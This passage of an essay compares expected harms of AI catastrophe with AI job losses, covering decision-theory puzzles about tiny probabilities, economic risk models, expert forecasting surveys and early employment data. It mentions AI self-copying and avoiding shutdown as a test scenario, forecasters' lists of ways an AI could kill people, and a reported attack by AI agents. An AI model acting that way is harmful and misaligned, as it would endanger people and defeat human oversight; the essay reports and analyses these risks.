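Bostrom himself gave a well-known example of the problem in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks he almost certainly won't. The mugger then raises the reward until its value, multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal assigns to receiving it, exceeds the value of the wallet. A person who always maximises expected value would hand over the wallet.

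Philosophers call the general view that would let a small chance of disaster dominate a ranking "fanaticism", without meaning it as an insult. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that, for any good outcome a person could have for certain and any probability above zero, there is some larger good that would be better to have with that probability. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) extends the idea to disasters, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. Applied to AI, this would mean that however unlikely a catastrophe was, a large enough one would rank above certain mass unemployment.

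Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how reasonable steps can lead there. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After n swaps, the expected number of years is:

10ⁿ × 0.999ⁿ = 9.99ⁿ

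Each swap multiplies the expected years by almost ten, so refusing seems foolish. But after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, recommends giving up any sure thing for a minute chance of something vast. A timid theory at some point allows people to turn down a larger prize, however large, because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower. A third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

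In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating probabilities below some small threshold as zero, whatever is at stake. If the dying person ignored any chance below one in a million, they would accept 13,808 of the devil's swaps and refuse the next, leaving about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the night. Even a threshold of 1% would allow 4,602 swaps and leave a 99% chance of death. A threshold blocks the most extreme gambles but permits many that look almost as bad.

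It also makes the answer depend on how finely a person divides the possibilities. "Ten years of happy life" could mean thousands of slightly different lives, each too improbable to count. Someone could likewise split an AI catastrophe into a hundred detailed stories, find each one negligible, and dismiss the catastrophe even though their combined probability is not negligible. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. The repaired version is still timid, and they think timidity also has strange consequences. For example, if value has an upper limit and wonderful things in distant galaxies have already brought the universe close to it, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

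Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. The main evidence against it is that it feels absurd, and he argues that people's feelings about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

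Wilkinson also answers Monton's argument that maximising expected value brings good results only over a very long run of choices, longer than anyone's life. He says this may be a good reason for caution with one's own life, but countless people make moral choices, and their unlikely gambles can turn out well when taken together. This reply works better for many independent gambles than for extinction, which would prevent any further gambles.

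*Saving Fanaticism*, by Kowalczyk, offers another defence, but only for rescues. Suppose a volcano threatens two islands, and a captain can either reach the small one for certain or try for the large one with little chance of getting there. If nobody knows who is on which island, and the large one has enough people on it, heading there gives everyone a better chance of survival. Finding out who is where would not change how many people the captain could save, so heading for the large island still seems better. I find this argument about rescues hard to fault, but it assumes that the captain knows the odds.

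People almost never know the odds when probabilities are very small. Kowalczyk points out that if an expert puts a chance at 1 in 80 quadrillion, a minute error in that figure can determine whether the long shot is better or worse than saving one person for certain. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* similarly argues for sometimes treating such chances as zero, because evidence is usually too coarse to estimate them precisely. Someone can therefore accept fanaticism in principle and still refuse the mugger.

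### When expected loss has no limit

Economists faced a related problem when studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman set out what he called the dismal theorem. According to the theorem, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit under certain conditions, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

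One condition concerns how much people suffer as they become poorer. Economists often write the satisfaction from consuming an amount c as:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here ū is a constant, and γ measures how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines as consumption rises. When γ is 2, satisfaction at consumption c is ū − 1/c. Halving consumption doubles 1/c, so satisfaction falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

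The other condition is that the distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Under a bell curve with a known spread, it falls extremely fast. Weitzman argued that people have to estimate the spread from limited data and cannot rule out that it is much wider than it looks, and that this uncertainty makes the tail fat.

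The expected loss is infinite when both conditions hold. As a simplified example, suppose the probability of consumption halving n times is proportional to 1/n⁴ and the loss is proportional to 2ⁿ. Each outcome then contributes about 2ⁿ/n⁴ to the expected loss, which is 0.1 for 10 halvings, 6.6 for 20 and about 430,000 for 40. The contributions keep growing, so their sum is infinite. Under a bell curve, the probabilities would eventually shrink much faster than the losses grew, and the sum would be finite.

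William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and losses grow without limit as consumption nears zero. If the worst possible loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too, however fat the tail. Nordhaus has the stronger argument for most practical purposes, since people accept small risks of death for money every day and so do not treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. But a finite limit on losses can still be enormous, and the result may then depend mainly on where an analyst sets it.

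### Growth against the risk of extinction

The shape of the satisfaction curve matters just as much for gains. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up these figures to show the trade-off. It is best to keep using the AI until:

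v(c) = g ÷ δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and each consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, and if g is 10% and δ is 1%, they should stop when v(c) reaches g ÷ δ, or 10.

"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. In the model, people should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of growth to risk. A year of life starts out worth 6 times a year's consumption, and that multiple rises as people get richer. It rises faster when γ is higher, meaning that extra consumption loses its value more quickly. With γ at 1, people should stop after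 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5, so they should never start.

The other model treats AI as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, people face a one-time risk of extinction and, if they survive, enjoy faster growth and perhaps longer lives. The largest risk worth taking is:

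δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit. At 1.01 the limit is so high that infinite consumption would still justify a 93% risk, but at 2 or 3 it would justify only a small one. The same kind of limit would stop the devil's swaps. Longer lives justify much more risk because they directly offset the chance of dying. Giving more weight to the future can therefore lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

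These results are hard to apply to real decisions. Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would consider extinction worse. The model also leaves out safety work, which might reduce the risk before anyone has to take it.

Safety work is the subject of Jones's later model, which produced the recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP. It assumes that AI is coming anyway and that spending x reduces the risk of extinction to:

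δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk (δ₀) is 1%. Money could remove at most half of it (φ = 0.5). Jones sets α, the effectiveness of spending, so that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more to each American than a year's GDP per person. Jones's calculation gives no weight to future generations. Including one future generation the same size as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP. Allowing for risks of up to 10% instead of 2% raises the average best level across the simulations from 8.1% to 20.7%.

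### Where these puzzles apply

A 1% to 10% chance of mass death within a lifetime does not raise the puzzles that Pascal's mugging does. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, without counting future generations. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing, and refusing would not be fanatical. A critic who compares Hubinger's 10% estimate to Pascal's mugging therefore needs a separate argument that the estimate is far too high.

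The puzzles can return when one person decides what to do. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a government that buys their whole $400 billion package gets at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is small but ordinary for public safety. If the benefit is proportional to spending, a donor who gives $1,000 gets a chance of about 1 in 400 billion. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities would keep the money, even though the package is worth buying if enough people contribute. Wilkinson's point about many people acting together is strongest in this case.

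Tiny probabilities and future generations matter more to people who think extinction is very unlikely. At the prices used in the earlier comparison, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would cost about $4,800 trillion, against $2 trillion for the lost jobs, so the break-even probability of extinction is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million and counts only living Americans should rank the job losses higher. Counting all 8 billion people now alive, at the same price per life, would not change that ranking, because the expected loss would still be only about $0.1 trillion. To rank extinction first at those odds, they would also have to count a very large number of future people, and how to count them is disputed.

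It is hard to be confident in such a low figure. Bostrom observes that when an analysis finds a minute risk, the chance of a mistake in the analysis may be much larger than the risk itself. Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction at one in a million but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure. The mugger could use the same reasoning to make his promise look more credible, so anyone who uses it needs some independent evidence that the risk could be as high as 1%.

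## How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

In 2022 a group of superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million. Most other estimates are far higher, ranging from a small fraction of 1% to more than 50%, depending on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, how many years the forecast covers and how fast AI advances. The premise that catastrophe is unlikely therefore holds for only some kinds of catastrophe.

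### The expert panel of 2026

The most recent large set of forecasts comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. At its launch in 2025, the panel had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026 and covered major risks.

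The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the threshold used in the earlier comparison with lost jobs. With today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. Panel members answered for both the slow-progress and the rapid-progress scenario. The median expert gave these figures:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
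|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's figure of about a fivefold increase in risk under rapid progress is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, such as a nuclear war or a natural pandemic. With rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100. The institute then calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share to AI thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

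In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The panel's forecast on regulation offers some support for this expectation. The median expert saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

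Another question used a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and a 16% chance by 2031. Panel members most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems were the next most common answer.

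The survey also covered democratic backsliding and cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert forecast $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

### What "low-probability" leaves out

The panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 in 1,250 if progress is slow. It considered one that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 more likely than not. A critic who cites the first estimate as the chance of an AI catastrophe is being as truthful as someone who cites the second.

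Both thresholds differ from what most people picture when they hear "AI catastrophe". The lower one can be met by either of two very different amounts of harm. A single bad train crash can kill 50 people, and at the official US value of $14.2 million per life, 50 deaths come to $710 million. The botnet attack that Amodei fears, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would easily pass the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one. Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 experts, set their threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion. Extinction is a much more demanding standard than any of these.

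The number of years a forecast covers matters about as much. With rapid progress, a 1% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050 both work out at roughly 0.2% a year. Most of the rise therefore comes from the extra 20 years, and the experts apparently don't expect each year to become much more dangerous than the last. Someone who says catastrophe is very unlikely this decade can agree with someone who says a child born today has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it.

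The assumed pace of AI then moves the figure for 2050 between 1% and 5%. A reader who is unsure about the pace can average the two. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, as the economists in the jobs survey did, and treats every other case as slow gets:

(0.14 × 5%) + (0.86 × 1%) = 1.6%

If the chance of rapid progress is 50%, the estimated risk of catastrophe is 3%. If the chance is 80%, the estimate is 4.2%. These figures are slightly too low because they count middling progress as slow, and they are rough because they average two medians. More evidence of rapid progress could about triple the estimate but could not push it above 5%. To reach a higher estimate, a reader would have to think rapid progress is more dangerous than the experts do.

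### Progress since June 2026

The panel's central forecast was for slower progress than in the rapid-progress scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century, while superforecasters said 2047. The survey defined it as an AI system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the useful desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI is at least this capable by 2030.

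Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already seemed to underestimate the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

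AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The researchers' combined forecast, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave a 50% chance by about 2050. AI did so in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

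The proofs are good evidence for giving rapid progress much more than a 14% chance. They don't settle the matter, because a computer can check every step of a proof, which gives AI clear feedback that few other jobs offer, and because the scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would raise the estimate for 2050 from 1.6% to about 3%. The proofs don't justify raising the 5% figure as well, since the experts who gave it were already imagining AI that could do such things.

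### The tournament of 2022

The institute had asked about the same 10% threshold four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, reports these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
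|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to those the 2026 experts gave for slow progress. The AI experts were not told to assume rapid progress, but their 12% by 2100 is higher than the 10% the 2026 experts gave for that scenario.

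Much of the difference probably comes from who took part. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

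Teams that gave low figures argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places. Their opponents listed possible methods, including engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and added that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

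Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to pay the winners, the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3% instead of 12%. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have talked to each other a lot, which would help them guess one another's answers whether or not they were right about AI.

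Participants could earn money by persuading one another, yet few changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, which is easier when no one will check the forecast for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

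The superforecasters treated AI as a priority even though they thought a catastrophe was unlikely. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity's survival, each gave the largest share to AI. They may have thought work on AI risk was neglected.

### Sceptics against worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute held a longer discussion between people it had chosen because they disagreed. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with eleven experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the worried experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%,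 while the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments were not the reason they had changed their estimates.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90%, and the median worried expert at 88%.

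The two groups differed over what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

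The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared when the forecasts covered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human wellbeing in that time, and the worried experts gave a 40% chance. This suggests that many of the sceptics think disaster is a long way off, rather than absurd.

The groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar body that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that this would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected an average change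 of under a hundredth of a percentage point. If there was no such finding by 2030, the worried experts would worry less. Both groups still expected one of the strongest candidates to narrow the gap between their estimates, which was more than 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

The attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei is the kind of demonstration the sceptics were asking for, unless Mitchell is right that the engineers could have shut the model down.

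The near-term economic effects of AI did not turn out to be an important test of either group's views, so evidence about whether AI is destroying jobs would have done little to settle their argument about catastrophe.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

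The results don't show that the experts are also right about catastrophe. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and their accuracy over all 38 questions was nearly identical. Individual members of both groups did worse than a simple rule that predicts no change. The institute found no significant link between how accurate a person was on these questions and how much risk they saw by 2100.

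The superforecasters' mistake about AI is still some reason to raise their estimates, and their answers to a survey after the tournament suggest by how much. Those who replied gave AI a median 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When Hadshar and the institute's researchers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%, while the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Correcting the superforecasters' estimates for their slow expectations about AI would therefore close part of the gap, but they would still see much less danger than the experts from the same technology.

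### The survey of AI researchers

A far larger group has answered a less demanding survey. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the plainest version of its question about how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable, permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. For a reader who trusts every respondent equally, the mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss, since the median does not reflect how high the highest answers are.

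One reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. Researchers with strong worries about AI are therefore unlikely to account for the result, though nobody can know what the 85% who didn't respond would have answered.

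The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the other two. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Wording had a larger effect on dates. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date they gave for every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap is hard to defend.

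The choice between percentages and odds can matter even more. In a separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among answers given as a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower among answers given as odds of one in some number. An employee of the institute expected the answers of experts and superforecasters to vary much less, because they are used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but it was a guess, and some AI researchers may well write "5%" to mean only "very unlikely".

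Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer was in the 40–60% range.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates like these are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, as insurers count house fires, and no theory of advanced AI as good as the laws of motion that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Their estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and no forecaster has a track record on events of this kind.

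The institute's own studies support much of this. The sceptics based their estimates on the usual pace of change, while the worried experts based theirs on the fate of large mammals. This difference helped produce estimates more than a hundred times apart. Forecasters' accuracy over two or three years gave no indication of whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

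*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) goes further and treats the lack of evidence as a reason to doubt the danger. El Louadi argues that a catastrophe would require AI that keeps improving itself, which nobody had observed in the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed it. One piece of evidence is that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains should shrink as scores approach that limit. The wider argument also stops in November 2025. In September 2026, Amodei wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Human researchers still take part in that work, so it is not the runaway process Good described, but El Louadi's claim that no self-improvement had been observed is out of date.

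Karger answers the general objection by arguing that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A government that refuses to require safety tests because the estimates are poor has in effect judged the risk too small to justify the cost. If it states its estimate, others can dispute it and track how it changes, as economists have done with inflation forecasts since the 1960s. AI Impacts adds that the survey was useful even if its figures are rough, because it disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

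The government should not necessarily adopt a survey's median estimate, because a number that changes with the wording of the question can make a guess look like a measurement. Officials may be better off with policies that make sense whether the chance is 0.5% or 5%. But the objection that these estimates are unreliable weakens the case against the warnings at least as much as it weakens the warnings themselves. "Unlikely" is also an estimate of probability, and it is based on no better class of past events. A critic who says that nobody can know the chance of an AI catastrophe cannot also assume that the chance is low.

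Forecasters' disagreement does not always affect whether catastrophe or job loss ranks as the greater expected harm. If each lost job is valued at $200,000, the break-even probability for the deaths of a tenth of the population is about 0.4%. The superforecasters of 2022 put the probability higher, at 0.73% by 2050, and unlike the estimate of 10 million lost jobs, their figure did not assume rapid progress. At $870,000 per job, the break-even probability rises to 1.8%, so the ranking depends on whether the superforecasters' 0.73% or the 2026 experts' 5% is closer to the truth.

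## How certain the harms to jobs and wages are

When critics call AI's economic harms nearly certain, they could mean that some workers will lose jobs or pay, that total employment or average wages will fall, or that the loss will be large and lasting. Harm to some workers is close to certain and has probably begun. US statistics do not yet show a fall in total employment or average wages. Economists expect a large, lasting loss mainly if AI advances much faster than they thought likely when last surveyed.

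### How automation can create or destroy work

Automation can reduce or increase the demand for workers, even in the job it automates. Suppose the accountants in a town prepare 1,000 tax returns a year. Each return takes ten hours at $50 an hour, so it costs the customer $500. Software then takes over four of the ten hours, which economists call displacement. If the number of returns stayed the same, the accountants' work would fall from 10,000 hours a year to 6,000.

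But a lower price attracts more customers, and economists call this extra demand the productivity effect. Its size depends on how much money the software saves. The table assumes that accountants charge what a return costs them and that customers are equally sensitive to price in both cases.

| Software cost per return | Price per return | Returns per year | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
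| No software | $500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| $190 | $490 | 1,025 | 6,150 |
| $10 | $310 | 1,800 | 10,800 |

At $190, the software costs nearly as much as the $200 of labour it replaces, so the price of a return hardly falls and the accountants lose almost 40% of their work. At $10, they have more work than before. Firms have to raise pay to attract more accountants if there is more work than the current ones can do, while pay falls or some accountants leave if there is less. Customers who save $190 on a return will also spend the money on something else, which creates work in other trades.

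New tasks can also make up for lost ones. The accountants might use the software to offer year-round tax advice that used to be too expensive. Four hours of advice for each of 1,000 customers would replace all the lost work, even with the $190 software.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, says in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that automation brings large productivity gains only if machines do a task much more cheaply or much better than people. He thinks the larger benefit would come from AI that lets workers do things they could not do before.

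For the economy as a whole, average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. Average pay therefore rises if growth in output per worker more than offsets any fall in the labour share. According to the economists' study by the Forecasting Research Institute, standard models give no clear prediction about employment in the short run and predict no effect in the long run.

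That long-run result is less reassuring if AI can do everything. Once the software does all ten hours of work on a tax return, selling more returns creates no work for accountants. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled an economy with AI this capable. In his model, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

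The strongest evidence of harm so far concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the US. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work after AI tools became widespread. Software engineering and customer service are among the most exposed occupations.

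The 16% decline is relative to employment in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 16% of the exposed jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 8%, since 1.10 × 0.84 is about 0.92.

Several details suggest that AI caused the declines. Employment of experienced workers stayed steady. The declines were largest where AI does the work itself instead of helping a person do it. They remained when the researchers left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home, and when they allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a loss of orders. Pay changed much less than employment, which suggests that employers hired fewer young people but did not cut wages.

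Stanford economists updated their research in August 2026 and again found that the damage was greatest in entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). In December, IBTimes UK's *AI Jobs at Risk* (2026) reported that young workers' employment in highly exposed fields had fallen 13% since the launch of ChatGPT, and that the disruption was still concentrated in entry-level roles and routine tasks.

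The main reason for doubt comes from Denmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but no link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, firms that use it should have cut more of them than other firms. Firms without AI might conceivably have stopped hiring because they expected to adopt it soon, but changes in demand or in the supply of young workers could also explain the result. AI is a likely cause of the American decline, but researchers have not established that it is the cause.

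Unemployment figures show less damage. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Many graduates look for their first job in those months, and their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. If firms had begun replacing junior professionals on a large scale, it should have shown up then.

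Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, whom official figures leave out, raised the rate by almost two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations where people can work remotely, though this might have nothing to do with AI.

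The payroll and unemployment findings can both be right. A graduate who would once have become a programmer but now works in a shop is missing from the payroll count of programmers, yet the household survey counts that person as employed. Someone who goes back to university because they can't find a job drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. A stable unemployment rate could hide worse jobs and wasted training, but it does make a sudden collapse in graduate employment unlikely.

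### What workers and employers report

In July and August 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they thought was related to it.

Three per cent of the US labour force, which has about 167 million people, would be 5 million lost jobs. With a sample of this size, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 4%. Workers may also be wrong about why they lost a job, and the figure leaves out people who were never hired.

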